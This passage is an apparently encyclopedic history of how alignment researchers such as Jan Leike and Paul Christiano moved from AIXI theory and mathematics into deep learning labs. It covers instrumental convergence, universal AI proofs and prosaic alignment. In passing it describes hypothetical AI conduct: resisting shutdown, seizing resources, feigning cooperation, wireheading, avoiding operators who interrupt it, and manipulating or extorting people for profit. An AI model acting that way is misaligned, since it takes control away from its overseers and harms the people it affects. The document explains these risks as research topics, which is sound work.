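# Alignment theorists who retrained in deep learning to work in AI labs

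## Two accounts of where the labs' alignment researchers came from

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, especially when the system is more capable than they are. By 2017, researchers were working on it at DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, which both aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do). One of them, Jan Leike, became interested in the safety of such systems around 2012 and wrote a doctorate on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no computer can run. He then moved to DeepMind and began experimenting with neural networks, as he recounted in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019).

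The two accounts differ on how common it was for researchers to worry about AI before they took up machine learning. The labs may have filled their alignment teams with people who already feared that AI could cause human extinction. Or the teams may have grown out of ordinary research on making machine learning dependable, as the people doing it gradually took up longer-term problems. The evidence is mostly interviews with researchers about themselves, author lists and grant records, which differ a good deal in what they can prove.

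### The existential-risk argument around 2012

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre on such risks that closed in 2024. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), published just before deep learning took off, gave a compact version of the argument about existential risk from AI and defended two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means only skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a system could excel at all of these and have no goal except to calculate the decimals of pi.

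The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal: staying in operation, keeping the same goal, improving one's own reasoning, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A pi-calculating machine, for example, produces more digits with more computers, and none after someone switches it off. Even without any hostility to people, it would therefore have a reason to take resources that they need and to stop them from interfering. Bostrom also warned that a record of good conduct would be a poor guarantee, because such a system might cooperate only until it expected more digits from destroying people.

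The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, and leaves open whether anyone would build a machine with a bad goal. It matters for engineering because people find it hard to write down everything they care about. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, observed in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose a factory must divide a budget *B* between output, *x*, and pollution control, *y*, so that *x* + *y* = *B*, and the objective counts only *x*. The best solution is then *x* = *B* and *y* = 0. The objective doesn't penalise pollution control, but pollution control gets nothing because it competes with output for money. (If the two did not compete, *y* could take any value, which is why Russell wrote "often".)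 A more capable optimiser makes the problem worse because it gets closer to the extreme. Leike summarised the argument as "you get what you specified but not what you wanted" in another podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018).

Getting from there to extinction requires further premises: that someone will build systems much more capable than people, that their objectives will leave out something vital, and that nobody will correct the mistake in time. All of these were open to dispute in 2012. But none was about neural networks or any other technique, so a philosopher or mathematician who had never trained a model could accept the argument and worry about extinction years before learning to train one.

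### Deep learning, reinforcement learning and reliability research

Deep learning is machine learning that fits the parameters of many-layered neural networks to data. The usual example is AlexNet, an image classifier described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). It had 60 million parameters, was trained to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 categories, and made considerably fewer errors than earlier methods. Training adjusted the parameters a little at a time to make the network's answers agree with the labels as often as possible, so nobody had to write rules for telling a leopard from a jaguar.

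In reinforcement learning, an agent learns without labels, by trial and error, to collect as much numerical reward as it can. DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, combined this method with a neural network, which received the screen image of an Atari game and learned to estimate how many points each possible action would eventually bring. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports DQN's results on a linear scale where random play counts as 0 and a professional games tester as 100, so in a game where random play earns 100 points and the tester 900, an agent with 500 points rates 50. DQN also stored past moves and trained on them again, and its performance fell severely when its designers disabled this. Reinforcement learning was of obvious interest to people who already knew Russell's point about objectives, because the reward is an objective that somebody has to choose, and an experimenter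 can watch what the agent does with a bad one.

Reliability research aims to make machine learning systems behave dependably. It includes robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, verification (proving that a system satisfies a specification) and safe exploration (learning by trial and error without doing irreversible damage). One well-known problem is the adversarial image, a picture that an attacker has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough that a classifier that had labelled it correctly now gets it wrong. Leike explained to Wiblin and Harris that an attacker can do this without a copy of the classifier, by training a second network on the same data and finding an alteration that fools it. The altered picture tends to fool the original classifier too. A researcher can care about this problem because it affects self-driving cars, without having an opinion about human extinction.

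### Recruitment or convergence

According to the recruitment account, the labs staffed their alignment research mainly with people who were already concerned about existential risk when they joined. According to the convergence account, alignment research at the labs grew mainly out of reliability research, whose researchers later took up longer-term problems.

Several histories of the field lean towards recruitment as the explanation. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats existential risk studies, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with given resources) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly now) as foundational to AI safety. It describes a path from student reading groups and online forums into technology companies. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a piece of journalism from Transformer, traces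 alignment to Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that worked on the mathematical theory of aligned agents. It reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with their decision to enter the field.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, by contrast, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that they clustered around society and trust, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning and adversarial attacks. They concluded that AI safety naturally extends older engineering work on making aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe.

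Each of these studies used the sources most likely to support its own conclusion. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two indexes of published research for machine learning papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", a good way to find reliability research. They list among their limitations that they left out the online forums where people worried about existential risk did much of their writing. *Field building* examined forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research papers, and deliberately did not study parallel communities in depth. Neither study set out to count the people who worked on alignment at DeepMind or OpenAI.

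A field's ideas and its staff can also have different origins. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) names both safety engineering and the existential-risk writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the field's roots. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that Bostrom and Yudkowsky supplied the philosophical concerns and a 2016 paper turned them into a technical agenda. Both could be right about the ideas without settling whether the people who carried out the agenda had been persuaded by Bostrom or were machine learning researchers who liked the problems.

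*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) shows how little a research topic reveals about a researcher's motive. It describes a robot that cleans offices. If its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, it might switch off its vision so that it sees none. Methods it learned in offices might also be dangerous in a factory. The first fault is a small-scale example of Russell's misspecified objective, and the second is a standard subject of reliability research. The paper calls both "accidents". Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and the others at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. They wrote that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking superintelligent agents, and that invoking them can lead to needless speculation. A reliability researcher could have written that sincerely, and so could someone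 who feared extinction and wanted machine learning researchers to keep reading.

If the convergence account is right, alignment research grew out of mainstream science, as crash testing grew out of car engineering, whereas the recruitment account makes it an outside concern that acquired scientific tools. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that where people draw a field's boundaries affects whom governments treat as experts and which research reviewers take seriously. They reject defining AI safety by future catastrophes and also reject treating it as a branch of safety engineering. In their view, any work that aims to reduce harm from AI belongs to the field and should be judged on its merits.

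A researcher's background seems not to matter when judging a single piece of research, since an attack on a classifier works or fails whoever devised it. It matters more when outsiders weigh researchers' opinions. Suppose most members of an alignment team say that AI might cause human extinction. If they believed this before they had trained a network, their agreement does not show that working closely with the technology leads people to the belief, because they joined the team on account of it. If they came to believe it during years of reliability research, their agreement carries more weight, though they may have picked up the belief from colleagues rather than from studying the systems.

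### Who counts as a retrained researcher

A retrained researcher here means someone who was persuaded by existential-risk arguments, then learned deep learning, and then went to work in a lab. The recruitment account covers more people. It includes, for example, a deep learning specialist who read Bostrom and then joined an alignment team without having retrained. A computer vision researcher who joined such a team out of curiosity and grew worried there fits neither account well.

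The first condition is the hardest to establish. A forum post, email or application from the time would settle when someone became concerned, but most of the testimony is retrospective. Leike gave the date "around 2012" in a 2019 interview, when he led a team at DeepMind and had some reason to see his earlier career as heading there. He also said he got interested in AGI safety, which is weaker than being persuaded that AI might end humanity. Still, testimony is better evidence of motives than of dates, since only the person concerned can report a motive.

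Theses and publication lists provide evidence for the second condition. Leike's website lists a 2016 thesis on general reinforcement learning and a 2017 paper on deep reinforcement learning from human preferences. Such a list shows that someone had learned the subject by a certain date, but it omits the months of courses and failed experiments before the first paper. A grant for a period of study may help date those months.

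Lab work is the easiest to document, because other people record it as it happens. Papers list their authors' affiliations, and interviewers summarise careers. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, describes Leike's as a doctorate, a brief fellowship at FHI, then DeepMind and then OpenAI. These records show where someone worked but not why. Grant records don't show motive either, since a recipient may not share the funder's concern about existential risk.

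### How far apart the two communities were

The order of the three conditions matters because extinction was not already a common topic in machine learning. Leike told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that the machine learning and long-term safety communities had historically been "somewhat disjoined". He said the long-term side had begun with almost philosophical arguments, moved to abstract mathematics and only then to experiments, and that it published too much in vague blog posts that machine learning researchers would not read.

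Documents from the period support his account. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed FHI and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community" and said these groups had not focused much on modern machine learning. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) opened by stating that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

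The separation was never complete. Many AI researchers signed a 2015 open letter that called for work on avoiding AI's pitfalls, and two of the researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems* had already written informally about AI safety. The silence that *ARCHES* noted was in published agendas, and researchers may have privately held a concern that their colleagues found embarrassing.

The events that brought the two communities into contact fall between 2012 and 2016:

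- 2012: Krizhevsky and colleagues publish AlexNet. Bostrom's paper on the two theses appears in May of the same year.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* takes the existential-risk argument to a wide public. In November MIRI (2014) describes an online debate called "The Myth of AI" as partly a response to the book and to warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.
- February 2015: *Nature* publishes DeepMind's paper on the Atari-playing DQN.
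- December 2015: Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI, with the stated aim of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. A second well-funded laboratory is now hiring people who know deep learning and care about where it leads.
- March 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combines deep networks with a search through possible moves, defeats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *Concrete Problems* follows in June.

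## From universal AI theory to deep reinforcement learning

In 2012 nobody knew what kind of program would lead to AGI, which made AGI safety hard to study. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University (ANU), avoided this problem with his universal AI theory. It describes how an ideal general agent would act with unlimited computing time, leaving aside how anyone would build one. The ideal agent is called AIXI, and Leike moved to Australia to write his doctorate on it.

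### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI and its environment take turns for *m* cycles, the agent's lifetime. In cycle *k* the agent takes an action *a*ₖ, and the environment returns an observation *o*ₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward *r*ₖ. AIXI starts without knowing how the environment works, so it takes into account every computer program that could have produced the observations and rewards so far.

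These programs run on a universal machine *U*, meaning a computer that can run any program. Given a program *q* and a list of actions, *U* prints a sequence of observations and rewards. A program of length ℓ(*q*) bits has the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so every extra bit halves the weight and simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The weight of a possible sequence, written with the Greek letter xi, is the sum over all the programs that would print it:

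```
ξ = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),  over every q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ
```

This mixture gives AIXI the last two letters of its name. AIXI learns entirely by dropping programs from the sum when they fail to predict what happens. Suppose that only two programs still fit the record, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter has 2³ = 8 times the weight. It predicts a reward of 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, while the longer one predicts 0 for left and 5 for right. Left then scores 8 × 1 = 8 and right scores 1 × 5 = 5, so AIXI turns left. If the longer program predicted 9 for right, AIXI would turn right, even though that program is the less likely of the two.

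For a whole lifetime, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gave a formula that fits on one line. With ξ standing for the sum above, it is:

```
aₖ = arg max   Σ   …  max   Σ   (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ
        aₖ    oₖrₖ    aₘ   oₘrₘ
```

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The bracket is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life, and ξ weights it by how plausible that future is. Each Σ sums over everything the environment might return in a cycle, and each "max" picks the action with the highest total. The two alternate because AIXI sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The "arg max" at the far left returns the best action instead of its total.

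No computer can evaluate the formula, because it sums over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing anything, and no general method can identify those. The planning is possible in principle but enormous. Two actions and four possible responses make eight branches per cycle, and more than a billion after ten cycles. Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, which means that an algorithm can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike proved in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that exact AIXI is not limit-computable. One obstacle is that when two actions are equally good, increasingly accurate approximations may keep switching between them. An algorithm can, however, settle on an action whose value is within any chosen margin of the best.

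### Why people worried about AI took it up

The formula fixes every action AIXI would take, so a mathematician can try to prove things about its behavior. Hutter hoped such proofs would settle whether a superintelligent agent would be benign to humans or would kill or enslave them. He also asked whether AIXI would improve itself (probably, since that would bring more reward) and whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher. He said most of these questions were unexplored. Universal AI theory specified an agent mathematically, while Bostrom argued in prose, about machines in general, that almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources.

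Leike had taken a master's degree in computer science at Freiburg and worked on software verification, including proofs that programs eventually stop running. He told the Future of Life Institute that around 2012 he was wondering what to do with his career and "reading a whole bunch of stuff online" when he came across AIXI. Deep learning's capabilities were not yet clear, and AIXI appealed to him because he wanted to work on something general that would not go out of date.

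Leike made the same case more strongly in his 2016 thesis. In its conclusion, he quotes Bostrom's definition of existential risk, suggests that AI may be such a risk, and writes that "we have no idea how to solve these problems even in theory." If so, the place to begin was a formal theory of AI that surpasses people. Leike compared such a theory with Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on chess, which described a search through the tree of possible moves that no computer of the time could have completed. Computers eventually beat the world champion with a refined version of that search.

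The comparison holds only if the theory contains the right idea, as Shannon's did. The idea behind AIXI was that an agent with a simplicity-weighted mixture and enough planning would act as well as any agent could. Much of Leike's doctoral research showed that this was false.

### The fear of pulling the other lever

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a text depends on its language. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because a predictor receives the same data whichever machine defines its weights, and switching machines changes the bound on its total number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no similar result holds for AIXI, though many people had expected one. The difference is that an agent's actions affect which data it receives.

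Their most striking construction is the "dogmatic prior". (A prior is the set of weights an agent starts with.) Imagine a machine with two levers, where the left one pays 0.2 per cycle and the right one pays 1, the maximum. Take an ordinary mixture ξ and add an environment ν, which behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent keeps pulling the left lever but pays nothing for ever after the first pull on the right. The new mixture is

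```
ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ
```

for some small number ε, say 0.1. As long as the agent pulls left, ν and ξ predict the same things, so no experience can shift weight from one to the other. The share of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 91%, and ξ keeps the remaining 9%.

The left lever is worth 0.2 on average. AIXI puts 91% of its weight on hypotheses in which the right lever is worth nothing and 9% on hypotheses in which it is worth at most 1, so it values the right lever at no more than 0.09. It therefore pulls the left lever in every cycle and never learns that the right one gives five times as much reward. It would risk the right lever only if it already expected very little from the left one.

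This prior gives every computable environment some weight, which is all the theory requires. Leike and Hutter could build a similar prior for any computable policy, however bad, that would make AIXI earn almost exactly what that policy would earn in any environment. Hutter and Shane Legg, an earlier doctoral student of his who went on to co-found DeepMind, had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. AIXI gets the top score if the same machine supplies the weights for both the agent and the test, but its score can fall arbitrarily close to the minimum if the test uses a different machine.

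One objection is that such machines are contrived and nobody would choose one. Leike and Hutter accepted that their examples were unnatural in places, but nobody had found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. The result also somewhat weakened Hutter's hopes for safety. If AIXI can imitate nearly any policy, the formula alone does not determine whether a superintelligent agent would be benign, because that also depends on which machine is chosen.

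### Thompson sampling

AIXI fails at the levers because it always does what is best on average and so never experiments. In Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, the agent draws one environment at random, with a probability equal to its current weight, and acts as if it were the true one. After a while it draws again. At the levers it would usually draw the punishing environment and pull left, but sooner or later it would draw one in which the right lever is better, pull it, and find that no punishment follows.

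Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that this works in any countable class of environments that contains the true one, including the class of all computable environments. The agent has to follow each draw long enough to cover most of the future reward it cares about. In symbols, if *V*\* is the best value anyone could obtain from the present situation and *V* is the value the agent does obtain, then

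```
E[V* − V] → 0   as   t → ∞
```

where E is the expected value and *t* is time. So there is an objective sense in which a general agent can learn to act optimally, and it does not depend on the choice of machine.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues thought that one was probably impossible at this level of generality. A second weakness matters more to anyone worried about extinction. *V*\* is the best value obtainable from the agent's current situation, so a robot that has driven off a cliff counts as optimal, because its best obtainable value and its actual value are both zero. To bound the total reward that the agent loses through its mistakes, Leike and colleagues had to assume that the environment always allows recovery, which by definition excludes existential catastrophes.

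### A world with more than one AIXI

AIXI assumes that its environment is computable, but AIXI itself is not. It therefore assigns zero probability to any world that contains another AIXI, so the theory could not describe two such agents interacting. Game theorists had met a general form of this problem in the 1990s. Players who initially assign some probability to one another's actual strategies (a "grain of truth") and respond optimally will learn to predict one another. But the best response to a set of strategies is often too complicated to belong to that set.

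Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein illustrated this in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do. In their example, the only strategies are to cooperate until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and to defect from then on. A player who expects the opponent to use one of these strategies does best by also using one, so the set has a grain of truth. If the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response falls outside the set.

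Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein worked at MIRI, which had been developing reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a given program will print 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program itself consults the oracle. A program could ask which of 0 and 1 it is more likely to print and then print the other, which would contradict any fixed answer. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold, so it gives this program 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the program is equally likely to print either. With such an oracle, Leike and his co-authors built a class of strategies that includes every computable one and the best responses to mixtures over the class. If all the agents use Thompson sampling, they converge on an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain much by changing its strategy alone.

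Equilibrium does not guarantee good behaviour, since permanent betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma is also a Nash equilibrium. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, wrote that the 2016 paper had not fully correctly stated or proved a solution to the original problem, and supplied one. Work on the wider theory has also continued. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to agents that are part of the world they predict.

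### The games that AIXI did not win

In 2012 Hutter reported that a practical approximation of AIXI had learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. He said it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm could learn all of the hundreds of other arcade games from the 1980s, and thought a variant of the AIXI program might manage it. DeepMind's DQN came much closer to that goal a few years later, and in 2016 Leike wrote that neural networks easily outperformed the approximations of AIXI.

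He told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that the publication of DQN in *Nature* and AlphaGo's victory had made it "pretty clear" to him that deep reinforcement learning was going somewhere and that he should work on it.

The thesis suggests a slower conversion. It mentions AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, so Leike finished the text after March 2016, but it still describes the path to human-level AI as speculative. It also lists four ways DQN fell short. The program had no real memory, and its random exploration earned no points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must get past several obstacles before the first reward. It had no incentive to avoid irreversible mistakes, because it could always start a new game. Its design also didn't address wireheading, in which a capable agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task.

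After his doctorate, Leike spent about six months at FHI, which he told Wiblin and Harris he chose because he wanted to focus more on theory. The two successes he later named as decisive had already happened by then. They may have influenced him gradually, or they may have come to seem more decisive in hindsight. He changed his mind at about the time he moved from FHI to DeepMind, but the record does not show whether the change of mind or the move came first.

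### What theory had to say about DQN

Although Leike was good at proofs, he did not set out to prove things about DQN, and he explained why to the Future of Life Institute. Reinforcement learning theory has good convergence results for an agent that keeps a separate value estimate for each state in a table. An Atari game has far too many screens for that, so DQN uses a network that generalises from one screen to others, and then, he said, "all bets are off". He added that learning can break down with only two states, even with a much simpler approximation than a network.

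*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) includes a well-known example of this kind with two states. The first state leads to the second, and every reward is zero, so the correct value of both states is zero. The learner has a single adjustable weight, *w*, and estimates the value of the first state as *w* and of the second as 2*w*. The estimates are right when *w* = 0.

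The standard method, temporal-difference learning, moves the estimate for a state towards a target: the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state, multiplied by a discount for delay. Suppose that the discount is 0.9, that each update covers a tenth of the distance to the target, and that the learner updates only the first state. Then:

```
target    = 0 + 0.9 × 2w       = 1.8w
error     = 1.8w − w           = 0.8w
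new w     = w + 0.1 × 0.8w     = 1.08w
```

If *w* starts at 1, it should fall to 0, but the first update raises it to 1.08 and the second to about 1.17. The estimates for both states depend on *w*, so raising the first also raises the second, and each update increases the target by more than it increases the first state's estimate. After 50 updates *w* has grown by a factor of 1.08⁵⁰, or about 47.

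Updating the second state would help. If that state nearly always leads back to itself, its target is 1.8*w* and its estimate is 2*w*, so each update multiplies *w* by 0.96. Two such updates for every update of the first state are just enough to make *w* shrink. An agent that learned only from its current behaviour would spend most of its time in the second state and update it often. DQN learns from stored moves that it made under earlier policies, so it may not update the two states in the right proportions. It combines the three parts of the "deadly triad": estimates that generalise across states, targets built from other estimates, and data from a policy other than the one it is learning about.

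Yet DQN worked, and Van Hasselt and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, tried to find out why by training 336 variants on 57 Atari games, three times each. They limited the rewards so that no true value could exceed 100, which meant any larger estimate had to be wrong. With the simplest learning rule, estimates passed 100 in 61% of the runs and often rose above a million. But they usually came down again, and they didn't grow without bound in any run. Taking the targets from an older copy of the network, as DQN does, made estimates above 100 much rarer, though in the two-state example this only slows the growth. The researchers had also expected larger networks to be more stable, but they were less stable.

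These experiments came after Leike had changed course, but they support his decision. Theory had identified a real danger, but engineers needed a large set of training runs to learn how often it would arise and whether a bigger network would help. Progress on the proofs has been slow since. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) proves that temporal-difference learning converges for two-layer networks under a stability condition, but only in an idealised limit, with no guarantee for a network of finite size.

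### Leike's verdict

Leike told the Future of Life Institute that someone without the theoretical tools can try to develop them, as many clever people had long tried to do, or use other tools. He chose experiments because people could already modify and test existing agents. In the earlier interview with Wiblin and Harris, he had said that few people were doing experimental safety work, which left plenty to discover. Theory just seemed harder to him, but he did not think that everyone should give it up.

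He still valued AIXI as a rough picture of an advanced agent that learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. It also showed him that the reinforcement learning problem has a solution in principle. His mistake, he said, was "getting lost in some of the technical details", which matter for publishing a paper but are less useful for understanding the machines people will build. The choice of universal machine may be one such detail, since nobody will ever run AIXI. The lever example seems to carry over better to trained agents, which can also keep avoiding something harmless because their early experience gave them no reason to try it.

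Leike also gave a less mathematical reason for moving. By 2019 he doubted that theorists could make AGI safe by working out the right algorithm and handing it to engineers. He thought that alignment would depend on the whole training procedure, and that the people working on it needed to be part of the project that built AGI. This would have been a reason to join a lab even if the theory had been going well. However, he gave it about three years after he moved, and a lab employee could be expected to believe it.

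### Everitt and Orseau, who kept to theory

Tom Everitt was a doctoral student in Hutter's group at the same time as Leike, and the two wrote a paper on decision theory together in 2015. Leike also cited Everitt's work on self-modifying agents and wireheading in his thesis. Everitt went on to DeepMind as well, and Leike's website lists them both as co-authors of a 2018 research plan for reward modelling.

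But Everitt kept working on theory. At DeepMind he worked on causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decisions, the facts that those decisions affect and the agent's reward, with arrows from causes to effects. For example, a program that recommends articles might earn reward for clicks. Its choice of articles affects readers' opinions, which affect what they click on. Because this path from decision to reward runs through readers' opinions, the program may have an incentive to change them. Removing the path removes the incentive. As in universal AI theory, the conclusion does not depend on how the agent is built, but the diagrams describe particular training setups that an engineer could change. They cannot show whether a given network will learn to exploit the incentive.

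Laurent Orseau was at DeepMind before either of them. The paper on Thompson sampling lists him there in February 2016, when Leike was still at ANU. Several years earlier, he had shown that AIXI does not always learn to act optimally, and had written with Mark Ring about agents that tamper with their own rewards. In 2016 he and Stuart Armstrong of FHI published a paper on safely interruptible agents. Suppose a robot earns more for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors, but its operator switches it off and carries it in whenever it rains. If the robot learns from these interruptions as it does from any other experience, outdoor work will look less rewarding than it is, and the robot may learn to stay inside or to avoid the operator.

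Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change the behaviour it eventually learns. They proved that Q-learning, the method on which DQN is based, already has this property under suitable conditions. Q-learning estimates the value of the best available action whatever the agent did, so an action forced by the operator does not distort the estimate. Learning about one policy from the results of another is also part of the deadly triad. The proof covers agents that keep their values in a table and does not automatically extend to a network like DQN's.

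Papers from 2024 still listed Everitt and Orseau at Google DeepMind. Hutter had joined them there while keeping his post at ANU, according to the author list on a paper by Wyeth and colleagues. Leike had left and was at Anthropic.

Of the three, only Leike is clearly a retrained researcher. His 2016 thesis is especially useful evidence because he wrote it before his first deep learning paper, so it does not rely on his later memory. In it, he discusses existential risk at length, thanks MIRI and FHI for travel money, and thanks friends for encouraging him to read more of *Less Wrong*, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. The thesis does not confirm that his concern went back to 2012. He presents extinction as a possibility to take seriously, but does not say how likely he thought it was.

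Everitt was working on AI safety before he joined DeepMind, which supports the recruitment account if he chose that work because he feared catastrophe. But he kept using his theoretical methods there rather than switching to deep learning. The recruitment account has even less support in Orseau's case. His publications show an early interest in how ideal agents might misbehave, but he could have come to that question through the mathematics alone, since an agent that maximises reward and can alter its own reward signal is an interesting problem even to someone who doesn't expect it to cause a catastrophe. That route to a safety team starts from neither existential-risk arguments nor reliability research.

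## From mathematics, theoretical computer science and economics

Unlike Leike, who came from a branch of AI, Paul Christiano started in mathematics, which he studied at MIT. He then joined the theory group at Berkeley, whose members prove theorems about what computers can do efficiently. In 2017 he finished a PhD in learning theory (the mathematics of how much data and computation a program needs to learn). He then went to OpenAI and later ran its work on aligning language models, according to the introduction to his 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

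Christiano became interested in AI several years before he worked on neural networks. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he began thinking about it "in 2010 or so", and he dated his first forecast of when advanced AI would arrive to 2011. Those dates are from memory, but there is an earlier record in Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), the funder's summary of a conversation with him about risks from AI. It appeared in May of that year, seven months before OpenAI was founded.

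In that conversation he was unsure whether faster AI progress would raise existential risk overall. Society would have less time to prepare, but AI might help with other existential risks. He thought a funder that cared about safety would probably reduce the danger by entering the field, even if some of its money sped AI up, because it could push the field in a safer direction. A worried researcher considering joining a lab could have reasoned the same way.

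Christiano's idea of what alignment required also changed. In 2012 he proposed defining an AI's goal through the conclusions a person would reach after long reflection in an idealised simulated environment. He later said, in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), that he had "reasoned incorrectly about lots of things" in this period. He had believed that an AI must understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. By 2019 he thought a system only needed to respect people's short-term wishes well enough for them to stay informed and be able to correct its course.

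The newer goal was much closer to machine learning, since researchers can ask people to judge what an existing system does. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in 2021, Christiano said that researchers might as well ask people "Is this good?" instead of using more sophisticated methods to infer their values.

He spent a few months teaching himself machine learning before he started. In the same session he said he had stayed at OpenAI so long largely to help establish an alignment team there. He thought that even if alignment was not especially hard, people might fail at it by doing a poor job under time pressure, and that a team with practice on the best models would do better. If alignment was very hard, the team could test other people's new ideas and get the lab to adopt them.

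### The argument for "prosaic" alignment

In November 2016 Christiano published the argument behind this choice. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can replicate human behaviour but involves no new ideas about how intelligence works. Its builders would use known methods with more computing power, more data and a lot of adjustment. The argument has four premises:

1. Prosaic AGI is plausible.
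2. Nobody knows how to align it, and building it would not teach people how.
3. Researchers can start on the problem now, because existing systems are similar enough.
4. Work on alignment matters most if AGI arrives soon, and in that case it is more likely to be prosaic.

Christiano concluded that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

The first premise is quite weak. Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, because nobody had a convincing argument against it and learning algorithms had done surprisingly well over thirty years compared with methods that required an understanding of thought. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that in 2016 he expected no "crazy AI" for five years and then a 1% or 2% chance each year. Compounded from 2021 to 2040, that comes to between 17% and 32%. Christiano needed only to think that deep reinforcement learning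 might be going somewhere, whereas Leike had moved because he was convinced that it was.

For the second premise, he imagined an automated company trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. At first it makes cheaper widgets, and its shareholders keep the proceeds because they control its hardware and its reward. A more capable version might also influence governments, or manipulate and extort people, and eventually neither its owners nor the police could restrain it. The shareholders would like it to pursue their interests more broadly, but reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can easily calculate, and profit is much easier to calculate than those interests.

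People could respond by limiting what such systems may do, but anyone who ignores the limits gains an advantage over everyone who respects them. Christiano therefore wanted aligned systems to be competitive, meaning about as useful as any others people could build. On AXRP, he described the case that frightened him most, in which a system's outputs are unusually likely to be profitable and unusually likely to be disastrous, and nobody understands the reason for either. A cautious company could decline to use them, but its competitors would take the profits and end up "steering the course of humanity".

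The third premise addressed the objection that nobody knew what AGI would look like. Christiano replied that most alignment proposals depend only weakly on details such as the network's architecture, and that there is a limit to how much the details could matter. If alignment needs a completely different solution for each possible design, and the most likely design has a probability of 40%, a team that works on that design now has a 40% chance of working on the right problem. Knowing the design in advance could therefore make its work at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as productive. In general the limit is 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely design.

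The fourth premise explains how a possibility can deserve the most attention without being the most likely. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as it would be if AI arrived later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. Take an illustrative 10% chance of early arrival:

```
early:  10% × 10  =  1.0
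late:   90% ×  1  =  0.9
```

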